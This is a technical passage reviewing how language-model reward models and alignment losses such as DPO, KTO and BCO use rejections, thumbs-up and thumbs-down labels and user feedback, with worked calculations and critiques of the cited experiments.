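If 100 annotators judge a pair and 24 choose the first response, 9 choose the second and 67 reject both, the two responses' scores are $\log(24/67) = -1.03$ and $\log(9/67) = -2.01$. With only a few annotators per pair, the reward model again has to rely on similar pairs.

When annotators see only one response, the chance of accepting it is $\sigma(r)$, so a score of zero means that half of them would accept it. The score measures distance from the acceptance threshold, which may vary by task, so it doesn't measure quality on a common scale. Rho and Lee expect people to demand more of a factual answer than of creative writing. A factual answer and a poem that both score 1 are equally far above their own thresholds, but they may not be equally good.

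### Training on rejections

Training maximizes the log-likelihood of the recorded decisions. For one decision $d$, which is either the number of the chosen response or 0 for a rejection, this is

$$\log P(d \mid x) = r(x,y_d) - \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{r(x,y_j)}\Big), \qquad r(x,y_0) = 0$$

A rejection pushes down the score of every response, and the size of each push equals the probability that the model had given to choosing that response. If the scores are (2, 1), the pushes are 0.67 and 0.24. If the scores are already (−1, −2), the pushes are only 0.24 and 0.09, because the model had given rejection a probability of 0.67.

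With the reject-all option, choosing a response can also change the overall level of the scores. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the chosen score up with the same force as it pushes the rejected score down, so it doesn't directly change their average. With the reject-all option, the two forces can differ. If the scores are (−1, −2) and an annotator chooses the first response, the loss pushes its score up with a force of 0.76 and the other down with a force of 0.09. The upward force is larger because the annotator could have rejected both responses but didn't, which is evidence that the first is acceptable.

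Rejecting every response loses the ranking between them. An annotator who rejects both wrong routes doesn't show which one is shorter, and Yao and colleagues used that kind of information to improve their model. A developer could collect both rankings and rejections by asking annotators to choose the better response first and then asking whether it is acceptable.

When the policy is weak, annotators may reject most of what they see, and a developer may be tempted to thin out the rejections to get a more balanced dataset. Rho and Lee warn against this. Let $Q(i)$ be the share of decisions that go to option $i$ in the original data, and $H(i)$ the share after resampling. The learned score becomes

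$$r'(x,y_i) = r(x,y_i) + \log\frac{H(i)}{Q(i)} - \log\frac{H(0)}{Q(0)}$$

Suppose annotators reject both responses 60 percent of the time and choose each response 20 percent of the time. If the developer resamples the data so that each outcome makes up a third, every score rises by $\log 3 = 1.10$. A response with a true score of −1 then gets 0.10 and is treated as acceptable.

This does not harm the ranking, and a developer who knows both sets of shares can subtract the shift afterwards. But the correction needs some rejections. Without any, $H(0) = 0$ and the shift is infinite, because training can always improve the fit by raising all the scores together. Deleting the rejections, as the HelpSteer researchers did, therefore leaves the constant undetermined again. Rho and Lee suggest treating a high rejection rate as a sign that the policy needs more work, such as further training on good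 examples.

### Why more samples can let more bad responses through

If the reward model has a meaningful zero, a system that uses best-of-N sampling can abstain when even the best of the N responses scores below zero, either by declining to answer or by passing the request to a person. The system's worst mistake is a *false acceptance*, which is returning a response whose estimated score is positive but whose true score is negative.

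On hard prompts, drawing more samples makes this mistake more likely. Suppose that every response the policy writes to some prompt is bad, and that the reward model wrongly scores 5 percent of them above zero. Best-of-N returns one of these wrongly scored responses whenever at least one is among the N samples. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is $1 - 0.95^N$, which is 5 percent for one sample, 19 percent for four, 56 percent for 16 and 81 percent for 32.

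If the policy sometimes writes a good response, an extra bad sample can beat a good response that would otherwise have won, but only an extra good sample can turn a false acceptance into a correct one. Rho and Lee argue that if good responses are rare enough, the harm from extra bad samples outweighs the benefit from extra good ones, so false acceptances increase with N. The trend can reverse if N is large enough for good responses to turn up regularly.

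*Whether or Where?* (2026) considers a reward model whose scores track true quality up to a point, beyond which higher scores go with lower quality. With such a model, the expected quality of best-of-N peaks at some finite N and then falls. The peak can differ between easy and hard prompts, so a developer who looks only at average quality may choose the wrong N for many prompts.

### Sampling in batches

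Rho and Lee's remedy, which they call *best of mini-N in-loop*, splits a budget of N samples into smaller batches. After each batch, if the highest-scoring response so far scores above a threshold, the system returns it and stops. Otherwise it draws another batch. When the budget runs out, the system either returns the best response it has or abstains.

With the threshold fixed at zero, the method mainly saves time, because the system stops as soon as it finds a response that looks acceptable. Rho and Lee call this setting the *inference accelerator*. In the other setting, the *alignment guardrail*, the threshold rises with the number of samples drawn to offset the growing risk of a false acceptance.

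To set the thresholds, they first look for hard prompts. They draw 150 responses to each candidate prompt and count how many the reward model scores above zero. They call the prompt hard if a binomial test at the 1 percent level shows that the count is too low for a policy that writes acceptable responses 5 percent of the time. With 150 responses, a prompt is hard if at most one response scores above zero.

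They then pool the scores from all the hard prompts. Let $F(s)$ be the share of these scores at or below $s$. The threshold $\tau_N$ for N samples solves

$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0)$$

The left side is the chance that the best of N responses scores at or below $\tau_N$, and the right side is the chance that a single response scores at or below zero. If $F(0)$ is 0.995, for example, a single response to a hard prompt has a 0.5 percent chance of passing. If the threshold stayed at zero, the best of 16 would have a 7.7 percent chance. Raising the threshold to $\tau_{16}$ brings this back to 0.5 percent. In Rho and Lee's experiment, the threshold rose from 0.260 for four samples to 0.599 for 16 and 0.748 for 32.

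There are two problems with this calibration. The formula allows for one check, but the system checks after every batch. With two batches a bad response has two chances to pass, so the false acceptance rate can be up to twice as high as intended, and with eight batches up to eight times. The more serious problem is that the reward model's own scores determine which prompts count as hard. If it wrongly gives positive scores to 10 percent of the bad responses to a prompt, that prompt almost certainly won't count as hard, and those scores won't affect the thresholds. The calibration therefore excludes the prompts on which the reward model often makes this mistake, which produce a disproportionate share of the false acceptances.

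### The movie-review experiment

Rho and Lee tested the method on a toy task, continuing movie reviews in a positive tone. They used the IMDB collection of reviews and a very small language model, the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3. They first trained the model on 10,000 positive reviews to write the rest of each review from its first 21 tokens (words or word pieces). They then gave it the openings of 12,000 negative reviews and had it write two continuations of each.

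Rho and Lee used a program as the annotator. A sentiment classifier gave each continuation a probability $p$ of being positive, which they converted to a true score of $2(p - 0.5)$. The score runs from −1 to 1, and anything above zero counted as acceptable. The program added Gumbel noise to the two continuations' scores and to the reject-all option's score of zero, then chose the option with the highest total. The noise was large relative to the range of scores, so the program would reject two continuations with the best possible score 16 percent of the time, and two with the worst possible score only 58 percent of the time. Rho and Lee trained the reward model on 10,000 of these decisions.

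They tested it on 1,000 prompts from the IMDB test set. With ordinary best-of-N, false acceptances (bad responses that passed as good) rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, even though the mean true score also rose, reaching 0.486. The guardrail, with two batches of 16, cut false acceptances by 70 percent, to 63, and the mean true score fell only slightly, to 0.466.

The full breakdown is less flattering:

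| Method | Good, accepted | Bad, accepted | Bad, rejected | Good, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 1,539 | 210 | 177 | 74 |
| Guardrail, two batches of 16 | 1,053 | 63 | 336 | 548 |
| Accelerator, two batches of 16 | 1,510 | 225 | 192 | 73 |

Each row adds up to 2,000, although Rho and Lee report using 1,000 test prompts. They don't explain the discrepancy, so the proportions are probably more reliable than the counts.

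The guardrail avoided 147 false acceptances but rejected 474 more good responses than best-of-32 did, or about three good responses lost for every bad one stopped. The share of good responses it accepted fell from 95.4 to 65.7 percent. The mean true score doesn't show this loss, probably because it includes the responses that the guardrail rejected. About 80 percent of the selected responses were good with either method, so the guardrail mostly changed which ones the system approved. The trade might be worthwhile for medical information, where a bad answer can do real damage, but a writing assistant that rejected a third of its good drafts would annoy people.

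The guardrail reduced false acceptances because of its higher thresholds, not its batches. The accelerator used the same batches with a threshold of zero and had 225 false acceptances, slightly more than best-of-32, though it reduced the average time per prompt from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds. A further test would be to apply the threshold of 0.748 to ordinary best-of-32, which might do about as well as the guardrail without the batches.

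The experiment also doesn't test whether collecting rejections is the best way to find the threshold, because all three methods used the same reward model. A developer could train an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and set the threshold using a small set of labeled examples. That might be cheaper, but a single threshold would miss any variation between prompts.

The biggest limitation is that the simulated annotator followed the choice model exactly. Its noise was independent across options, and its threshold was the same for every prompt. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a threshold when its assumptions hold, but real annotators may violate all of them. Real annotators also have to judge qualities that are harder to see than the tone of a movie review. For example, an annotator who doesn't check the time difference might accept 10 pm in Singapore.

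### Near-identical responses

Independent noise gives the choice model a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means the odds between any two options stay the same whatever other options are available. The standard counterexample is commuters choosing between a car and a red bus. Adding an identical blue bus should split the bus riders and leave the number of drivers unchanged, but the model predicts that it will draw commuters from both the car and the red bus.

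The same problem affects rejections. According to the formula, annotators reject a response with a score of −2 about 88 percent of the time when they see it alone. The predicted rejection rate drops to 79 percent with two copies and 42 percent with ten, because the formula adds separate random noise to each copy's score, giving each one another chance to be good enough. Real annotators would presumably reject ten copies of a bad response as readily as one.

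This matters for training because two samples from one policy are often nearly the same. If annotators treat them as a single response, the reward model scores both too low by $\log 2 = 0.69$. A response that half of annotators would accept by itself then scores −0.69 instead of 0 and looks unacceptable. For pairs, this is about the largest the error can be, and it leans toward rejecting responses.

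Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the assumption on language models. On Chatbot Arena, votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, which would turn a predicted win rate of 70 percent into 76 percent. They also had four AI judges choose among three answers to each of 200 prompts, collecting 138,400 judgments in all, including choices between pairs of answers. When the third answer was a near-copy of one of the other two, rather than an unrelated answer, it took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. The odds of choosing the remaining answer over that one rose by about 10 percent.

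But this result pooled choices over all the prompts. Related models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, which can produce this pattern even if every individual choice follows the formula. Within a prompt, the shift was only about 3 percent, with an interval that included zero, although two of the four judges showed a clear effect. The within-prompt figure is more relevant because a reward model compares responses to the same prompt. It supports Rho and Lee's view that the assumption is a tolerable approximation, at least for ranking. However, the judges had no reject-all option, so the experiment can't show how much near-copies distort the threshold.

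### Whose threshold it is

The model has one threshold per prompt, but annotators disagree about what is good enough. Like a soft label, the score doesn't show this disagreement. A response that half of annotators nearly always accept and the other half nearly always reject scores zero, the same as a response that leaves everyone undecided.

The wording of the instructions also affects the threshold. HelpSteer's annotators could reject a pair only for egregious failures, so a model trained on their rejections would learn a low bar. If the developer asked whether a response was good enough to send to a customer, annotators would probably reject many more pairs, and zero would mark a stricter standard. Developers should therefore have annotators apply the standard they want to enforce in deployment. Even then, the threshold may need updating, because *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting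 Pickier* (2026) attributes part of a rise in "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena to users' rising standards.

### Tests with human votes

No one appears to have replicated Rho and Lee's experiment with human annotators. The closest thing is an earlier project that used votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors can choose either answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad. In the data for *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 17.0 percent of votes were "both are bad" and 18.7 percent were ties.

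Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained language models on up to 1.5 million of these votes. Their system reads a prompt and predicts a score for each of 130 chatbots, without seeing any of their answers. To handle the "both bad" votes, they imagine an extra, bad chatbot whose score is always zero. With $a$ and $b$ as the two chatbots' scores, the probabilities are

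$$P(A) = \frac{e^a}{e^a + \lambda e^b + 1}, \qquad P(\text{both bad}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^a + e^b}$$

$P(B)$ is $P(A)$ with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability goes to ties. $\lambda$ corresponds to $\nu$ in Rao and Kupper's model of ties. When $\lambda = 1$, there are no ties and the formula is the same as Rho and Lee's.

Having both a tie button and a "both bad" button solves the problem that a tie button alone has with weak pairs, because a tie now suggests that both answers are good. With $\lambda = 2$, the model predicts 23 percent ties and 9 percent "both bad" for scores of (2, 1), but 4 percent ties and 67 percent "both bad" for scores of (−1, −2).

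Frick and colleagues built a router that sends each prompt to whichever of 34 chatbots has the highest predicted score. They tested four versions live on Chatbot Arena, with 8,616 votes in total, and the best version scored 1389, compared with 1364 for the strongest single chatbot. This shows that developers can train on "both bad" votes at scale and get a useful model. But because the router only compares scores, its success depends on ranking the chatbots correctly and is little evidence that zero is in the right place. The router also predicts scores before any chatbot answers, so it can't detect a bad response from a chatbot that is usually good.

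Another approach is to include abstentions among the responses. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, gave four language models questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, along with passages from a legal handbook. In half the cases they left out the passage needed to answer. If one model then abstained for lack of information and another answered anyway, the abstention became the chosen response in a preference pair. AI judges supplied the labels.

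An abstention can serve as a threshold in ordinary comparisons. A developer can check whether an answer scores higher than an abstention to the same prompt, and the prompt's constant cancels because both scores include it. But the method needs at least one model to abstain. If all four models answered a question when the necessary passage was missing, Franzone and colleagues treated the responses as tied and discarded them, so their dataset contains no pairs from these cases.

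## Training on single responses marked good or bad

Most chat services show the user one answer with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. Each click is an *absolute label*, a judgment of one response by itself. DPO can't use these labels because its loss requires a pair of responses. Two methods from 2024, KTO and BCO, keep DPO's implicit reward but compare each response with a shared reference point instead of a second response.

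### KTO

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their *prospect theory*, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to some reference point, each further dollar matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than equal gains. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) turned this theory into a training loss in *KTO*, replacing money with a response's implicit reward.

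As in DPO, the implicit reward $r(x,y)$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference model.

The reference point $z$ should be the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. That average equals $\beta$ times the *KL divergence* between the policy and the reference model, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Sampling new responses at every step would be slow, so KTO takes a batch of labeled examples and matches prompts with responses to other prompts. With $m$ such mismatched pairs,

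$$z = \beta \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \neq j} \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i)}\Big)$$

Suppose the policy learns to write polite text regardless of the prompt. The rewards of polite good responses rise, but so do the rewards of the mismatched pairs, so the gain over $z$ is small. To make progress, the policy has to learn what makes a response good for its own prompt. Training treats $z$ as a constant in each update.

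The *value function* then measures how far the response lies on the correct side of the reference point:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(r(x,y) - z) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(z - r(x,y)) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

Kahneman and Tversky's own formula uses a power function, which makes training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ (for "desirable" and "undesirable") set how much good and bad examples count. Writing $\lambda_y$ for whichever weight applies, the full loss is the average over all labeled examples of

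$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \lambda_y - v(x,y)$$

With both weights at 1, a good response has a loss of 0.5 at the reference point, 0.047 when its reward is three points above, and 0.953 when it is three points below. Each update changes the log-probability of the response with a force of

$$\lambda_y\, \beta\, \sigma(r - z)\,\sigma(z - r)$$

upward for good responses and downward for bad ones. The product of the two logistic terms is 0.25 at the reference point and only 0.045 three points away in either direction, so KTO learns little from examples that the policy already handles well or gets badly wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues see a benefit in this, because a good example with a very low reward may simply carry the wrong label. They also acknowledge that KTO can underfit by ignoring examples that are hard but necessary.

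Real feedback rarely contains equal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues found by experiment that the total weight of the good examples should be between 1 and 4/3 times that of the bad ones. With 1,000 good and 10,000 bad examples, for instance, each bad example has a weight $\lambda_U$ of 1 and each good example has a weight $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 13.3. They suggest giving the bad examples more total weight when avoiding harm matters most, as in reducing toxic output.

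### BCO

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the same task as ordinary classification. Their method, BCO, trains a classifier to predict the label. A classifier of this kind computes a number called the *logit* and passes it through the logistic function to get a probability. In BCO, the logit is the implicit reward minus a shift $\delta$, so training the classifier trains the policy. The loss is

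$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log \sigma(r - \delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log \sigma(\delta - r)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the good or the bad examples.

To see the connection with DPO, take one good response with reward $r_w$ and one bad response to the same prompt with reward $r_l$. Multiplying out two brackets gives

$$\big(1 + e^{-(r_w - \delta)}\big)\big(1 + e^{r_l - \delta}\big) = 1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)} + e^{-(r_w - \delta)} + e^{r_l - \delta}$$

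The logarithm of the left side is the BCO loss for these two responses, and the logarithm of the sum of the first two terms on the right is the DPO loss. The other terms are positive, so the BCO loss is always larger than the DPO loss, and lowering it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

The *reward shift* $\delta$ keeps that upper bound low. The two extra terms are smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between $r_w$ and $r_l$, so BCO sets it to the midpoint between the average rewards of the good and bad examples, using a running average. For example, when $r_w = -1$ and $r_l = -2$, the DPO loss is 0.313, while the BCO loss is 1.440 without a shift and 0.948 with $\delta = -1.5$.

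Implicit rewards usually fall on average during this kind of training, but KTO's reference point can't go below zero. Jung and colleagues found that the reference point dropped to zero early in a run and stayed there, and that KTO's policy ended up closer to the reference model than DPO's or BCO's did. BCO also corrects mistakes more strongly than KTO. For a bad response whose implicit reward is three points above the reference point, the gradient weight is $0.953\beta$ in BCO and $0.045\beta$ in KTO. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), which builds on BCO, lists this stronger correction as one of BCO's strengths.

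The link to DPO assumes that good and bad responses answer the same prompts. Real thumbs-up labels come disproportionately from easy prompts and thumbs-down labels from hard ones. The first version of BCO, from April 2024, corrected for this with a second classifier that estimated the chance of a thumbs-up from the prompt alone. Each thumbs-down was weighted by the odds of a thumbs-up on its prompt. If 90 percent of responses to a prompt get a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down there has a weight of 9, and if 10 percent do, the weight is 1/9. This makes the two sets of prompts comparable, but it gives almost no weight to prompts on which every response fails. The 2025 version dropped the correction and instead repeated thumbs-up examples to balance the classes.

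### Four samples, all marked down

Suppose the shortest route in a routing puzzle has length 4, and a model gives four answers with lengths 5, 6, 7 and 8. An annotator marks all four as bad. The table shows how strongly each method pushes each route's log-probability up or down at the start of training, with $\beta = 0.1$ and all weights set to 1. To use DPO, someone must first rank the routes.

| Route length | KTO | BCO | DPO, best against worst | DPO, all six pairs |
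|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.025 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| 6 | −0.025 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| 7 | −0.025 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 8 | −0.025 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

KTO and BCO push the probabilities of all four routes down equally. DPO needs one route labeled as chosen, so it pushes up the probability of the length-5 route even though that route is wrong. The net change in a route's probability can differ from these pushes, because an update for one response also changes the probability of similar ones. According to *MaPPO* (2025), DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response along with the rejected one.

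The policy's probabilities must still add up to one. In terms of the implicit reward, this means

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = 1$$

Unlike a separate reward model, a policy can't score every response to a prompt as bad, so if the four wrong routes have negative rewards, some other response must have a positive one. The four thumbs-down labels don't indicate which response should gain. Suppose the four routes started with 60 percent of the probability, the correct route with 1 percent and other wrong routes with 39 percent. If training halves the four routes' combined probability and the rest gain in proportion, the correct route rises only to 1.75 percent, while the other wrong routes rise to 68.25 percent.

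The gain may not be proportional either. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a *squeezing effect*, in which the probability taken from a penalized output goes mostly to whichever other output was already the most likely. A language model computes probabilities by exponentiating a score for each option and dividing by the total. A training step that lowers one option also raises the scores of the others, in proportion to their current probabilities. Here is one step of size 1 for a model with four possible answers:

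| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| After a thumbs-down on D | 73.4% | 16.4% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| After a thumbs-down on A | 46.4% | 28.2% | 12.7% | 12.7% |

If C is correct, marking down the unlikely answer D makes the model worse, because probability moves to A from C as well as from D. Marking down the likely answer A helps C. The damage is greatest for bad responses that the policy would seldom write, and these can easily appear when the labels come from an older model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) finds the same pattern in simple logistic regression and proposes weakening the downward push once a rejected response has become very unlikely. KTO and BCO already do this to some extent, since their push weakens as a bad response's reward falls.

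### Learning from thumbs-down alone

When every example is bad, there are no good responses to train the policy toward. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) shows that training can still work if the reference model guides the policy instead. The target is the reference model with its bad responses removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. In the example above, removing D would leave A with 66.7 percent, B with 22.2 and C with 11.1, so the correct answer C would gain probability instead of losing it.

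To approach this target, they maximize

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] - \kappa\, \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term lowers the probability of bad responses. Alone, it grows without limit as a bad response's probability approaches zero, and nothing keeps the good responses probable. The second term penalizes the policy for dropping responses that the reference model would write. Its weight $\kappa$ ($\beta$ in the paper) has to be large enough to preserve the good responses while the first term removes the bad ones.

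The derivation gives an exact weight for each prompt, $\kappa = 1/b$, where $b$ is the share of the reference model's responses that are bad. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use one constant for all prompts instead. Since $b$ can't exceed 1, the exact weight is at least 1, which fits their finding that, on simulated control tasks, learning from bad examples alone needed a weight above 1. Without the constraint, training could quickly collapse. Learning from good examples alone worked at any weight they tried.

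The formula also shows what happens when every response the reference model can write is bad. The bad examples are then a fair sample of everything it writes, and the two terms combine into

$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

plus a constant. If $\kappa$ is above 1, the best policy is the reference model itself, so training changes nothing on average. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the objective rewards moving away from the reference model in any direction. But if 5 percent of the responses are good and $\kappa = 2$, the best policy writes good responses 10 percent of the time. Negative labels can therefore amplify rare good responses, provided the reference model writes some and the developer has enough samples to separate them from the bad ones.

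In the language-model test, Abdolmaleki and colleagues drew four responses from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for each of 500,000 prompts. A reward model ranked the four, and the top two were labeled good and the bottom two bad. Training on the bad responses alone raised the reward when $\kappa$ was high enough, though training on both kinds raised it faster. The labels were relative, so two of the four responses were labeled good even if all were terrible, and the test doesn't show what happens when all four samples fail.

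A robot-stacking experiment shows how much negative labels can help when the data also contains good behavior. Imitating all 140,000 recorded episodes gave a reward of 24, and learning only from actions labeled good gave 27. Combining imitation with the bad labels gave 77, and adding the good labels raised this to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make the effect strong. They also note that the method needs an accurate estimate of the KL term, which they compute exactly at each token for language models.

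### Comparisons with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on seven models, from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia to a 30-billion-parameter Llama. They trained on three public preference datasets, splitting each pair into one good and one bad example for KTO. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the responses that imitation training would have used as targets. When both methods were applied after imitation training, KTO performed about as well as DPO at every size. Without imitation training, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

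They also discarded 90 percent of the good examples for the 7-billion-parameter Llama and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, and KTO still beat DPO trained on the full data. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt, which cut the training data for a Mistral model by 72 percent. KTO then won 63.1 percent of comparisons, against 60.0 percent for DPO and 65.2 percent for KTO with all the data. The margins of error were about 3.7 points, so its lead over DPO could be chance.

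These tests show that KTO doesn't need pairs, but they give little evidence about the value of absolute judgments, because "good" meant only that a response had beaten another one. Splitting the routing puzzle's weak pair this way would mark the wrong route of length 5 as good. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this way of converting pairs naive and expect a more careful one to work better.

Jung and colleagues came closer to testing absolute labels. They note that no benchmark with real binary feedback was available, so they used the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, counting the top score of 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. DPO received 7,221 pairs with unequal scores, and BCO and KTO received the same responses as 14,442 separate labels, of which 38.65 percent were thumbs-up. Since a pair with unequal scores can contain at most one 4, about 23 percent of the pairs must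 have had two thumbs-down responses, one of which DPO still treated as chosen.

With GPT-4o as the judge, BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the two smaller ones. This is encouraging for absolute labels, but Jung and colleagues didn't test the pairs with two thumbs-down separately, so the gain may not have come from those pairs. The comparison may also have been unfair to KTO. Jung and colleagues report a weight of 1.58 for the bad examples, which were already the majority, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues' rule would give the extra weight to the good ones. On two ordinary preference datasets, BCO roughly matched DPO, and KTO generally did worse than DPO.

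More recent comparisons have no consistent winner. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs of their own answers to school math problems. With 1.5 billion parameters and five runs per method, KTO averaged 50.5 percent and DPO 49.8, not a significant difference. With 7 billion parameters, KTO scored 80.2 percent and DPO 83.9, though each figure effectively comes from a single run.

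In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. After imitation training on both kinds of text, an 8-billion-parameter Llama won 68.5 percent of comparisons with human-written summaries when tuned with DPO and 55.4 percent when tuned with KTO. When a larger model supplied artificial preferences for the news articles, KTO won 83.0 percent and DPO won 78.5 percent.

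Code gives cleaner absolute labels, because a program either passes its tests or fails. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO paired a passing program with a failing one, and KTO used the same pool of programs with individual labels. KTO scored higher on five of seven measures, but no difference exceeded 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO's chosen program always passed, so its pairs also contained the absolute information. However, DPO can't form such a pair when every program fails, while KTO can still use the failures.

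### The order among bad responses

Binary labels discard the order among bad responses, which is the main objection to them. Yao and colleagues' gains from wrong-only pairs came from that order. With good-or-bad labels instead of comparisons, every answer in those pairs would be marked bad, and KTO and BCO would get no signal favoring a route of length 5 over one of length 8. Jung and colleagues list this loss among BCO's limitations.

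The objection applies only when both responses get the same label. If one gets a thumbs-up and the other a thumbs-down, the labels show which response is better as well as whether each is acceptable. Binary labels may therefore lose little information when the policy often writes acceptable responses. Comparisons become more valuable with a weak policy, because most pairs will have two thumbs-down.

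Supporters of binary labels reply that the labels are cheaper and more plentiful. A user can judge a single response during ordinary use, while a comparison requires the developer to generate a second response and get someone to read both. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO assuming that more data could make up for the weaker signal. But none of the experiments above compared the methods at equal annotation cost, and users who click a rating button may not be typical.

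Ratings on a finer scale can recover some of the ranking that good/bad labels discard. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest using a threshold to decide whether a rated response is good or bad, and giving more weight to ratings far from the threshold. If the length-8 route had four times the weight of the length-5 route, KTO would initially push the length-8 route down four times as hard. Both would still count as bad, but the difference in weight would steer the policy somewhat toward the shorter one. Developers who have both comparisons and labels can also train on them together.

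## What users' verdicts measure, and how their standards move

KTO and BCO treat every thumbs-up as a sign that a response was good enough and every thumbs-down as a sign that it wasn't. If real clicks worked that way, they would show whether a response is good enough, which comparisons can't. But few users click, and those who do may not be typical. People also approve of responses for reasons that have little to do with quality, and they come to expect more over time, even from a model that hasn't changed. These problems distort the labels in different ways, so each needs its own remedy.

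### How few people click

Meta has tested user reactions as a training signal on live traffic. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can add to a message from the Meta AI chatbot by pressing and holding it. About 0.1 percent of messages get one. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart, labeling each response 1 if it had one and 0 if it didn't. They oversampled responses with hearts so that these made up 10 percent of the data.

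This coding counts silence as a negative verdict. Suppose 600,000 out of a million responses satisfied the user and 1,000 of those got a heart. The other 599,000 would be labeled 0, and they would make up about 60 percent of all the responses with that label. A 0 therefore gives almost no information about whether a response satisfied the user.

The labels still contained useful information about which responses people like more. Given one message with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the one with the heart higher 85 percent of the time. Han and colleagues also used the reward model to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts when real users tried them.

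Scarce labels make it hard to measure improvements. In a later live test, each version of the chatbot answered about a million prompts, which would yield only about 1,000 hearts at the usual rate. One version got 9.7 percent more hearts than the baseline, or roughly 97 extra, with a 95 percent interval from under 1 percent to almost 19 percent.

User labels also rarely come in pairs. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of preference pairs about helpfulness, kept one random response from each pair, and labeled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these single responses was about 3 percent less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The gap shrank during training and became marginal beyond 100,000 samples. Some of it may come from discarding half the responses. But the test was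 easier than learning from real feedback, because the labels still came from careful comparisons and every prompt was equally likely to supply a good or a bad example.

One remedy for scarcity is to look for feedback in what users write next, such as a complaint that the answer missed the point. The results so far are mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of such messages helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that much of the apparent weakness of user feedback comes from evaluating with AI judges. They had models revise responses with and without the user's feedback. The revisions made with feedback fixed the targeted problem significantly more often, but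 AI judges frequently preferred the worse revision.

### Who clicks

Scarcity would matter less if the people who clicked were a random sample. Suppose a share $q$ of responses satisfies users, satisfied users click with probability $u$, and dissatisfied users click with probability $d$. If people click honestly, the share $f$ of clicks that are thumbs-up satisfies

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{u}{d}$$

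If 80 percent of responses satisfy users, but dissatisfied users are ten times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating, only 29 percent of ratings are thumbs-up. A much worse model, with only 29 percent of responses satisfying users, would get the same share if everyone were equally likely to leave a rating. Collecting more ratings of the same kind can't distinguish these two cases.

Taking logarithms shows that self-selection shifts every score by $\log(u/d)$, which is −2.30 in this example. Rho and Lee found the same kind of shift when a developer resamples rejections. The shift preserves the ranking but moves the zero point, so a response that 80 percent of users like looks unacceptable.

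Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, assume that dissatisfied users respond more often and try to correct for this. They cite a deployed system where raw feedback put quality at 34 percent and the corrected estimate was 83 percent. Their method groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and averages the estimates, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations rather than its share of feedback. If coding questions make up half of all conversations but only a tenth of the feedback, they get half the weight.

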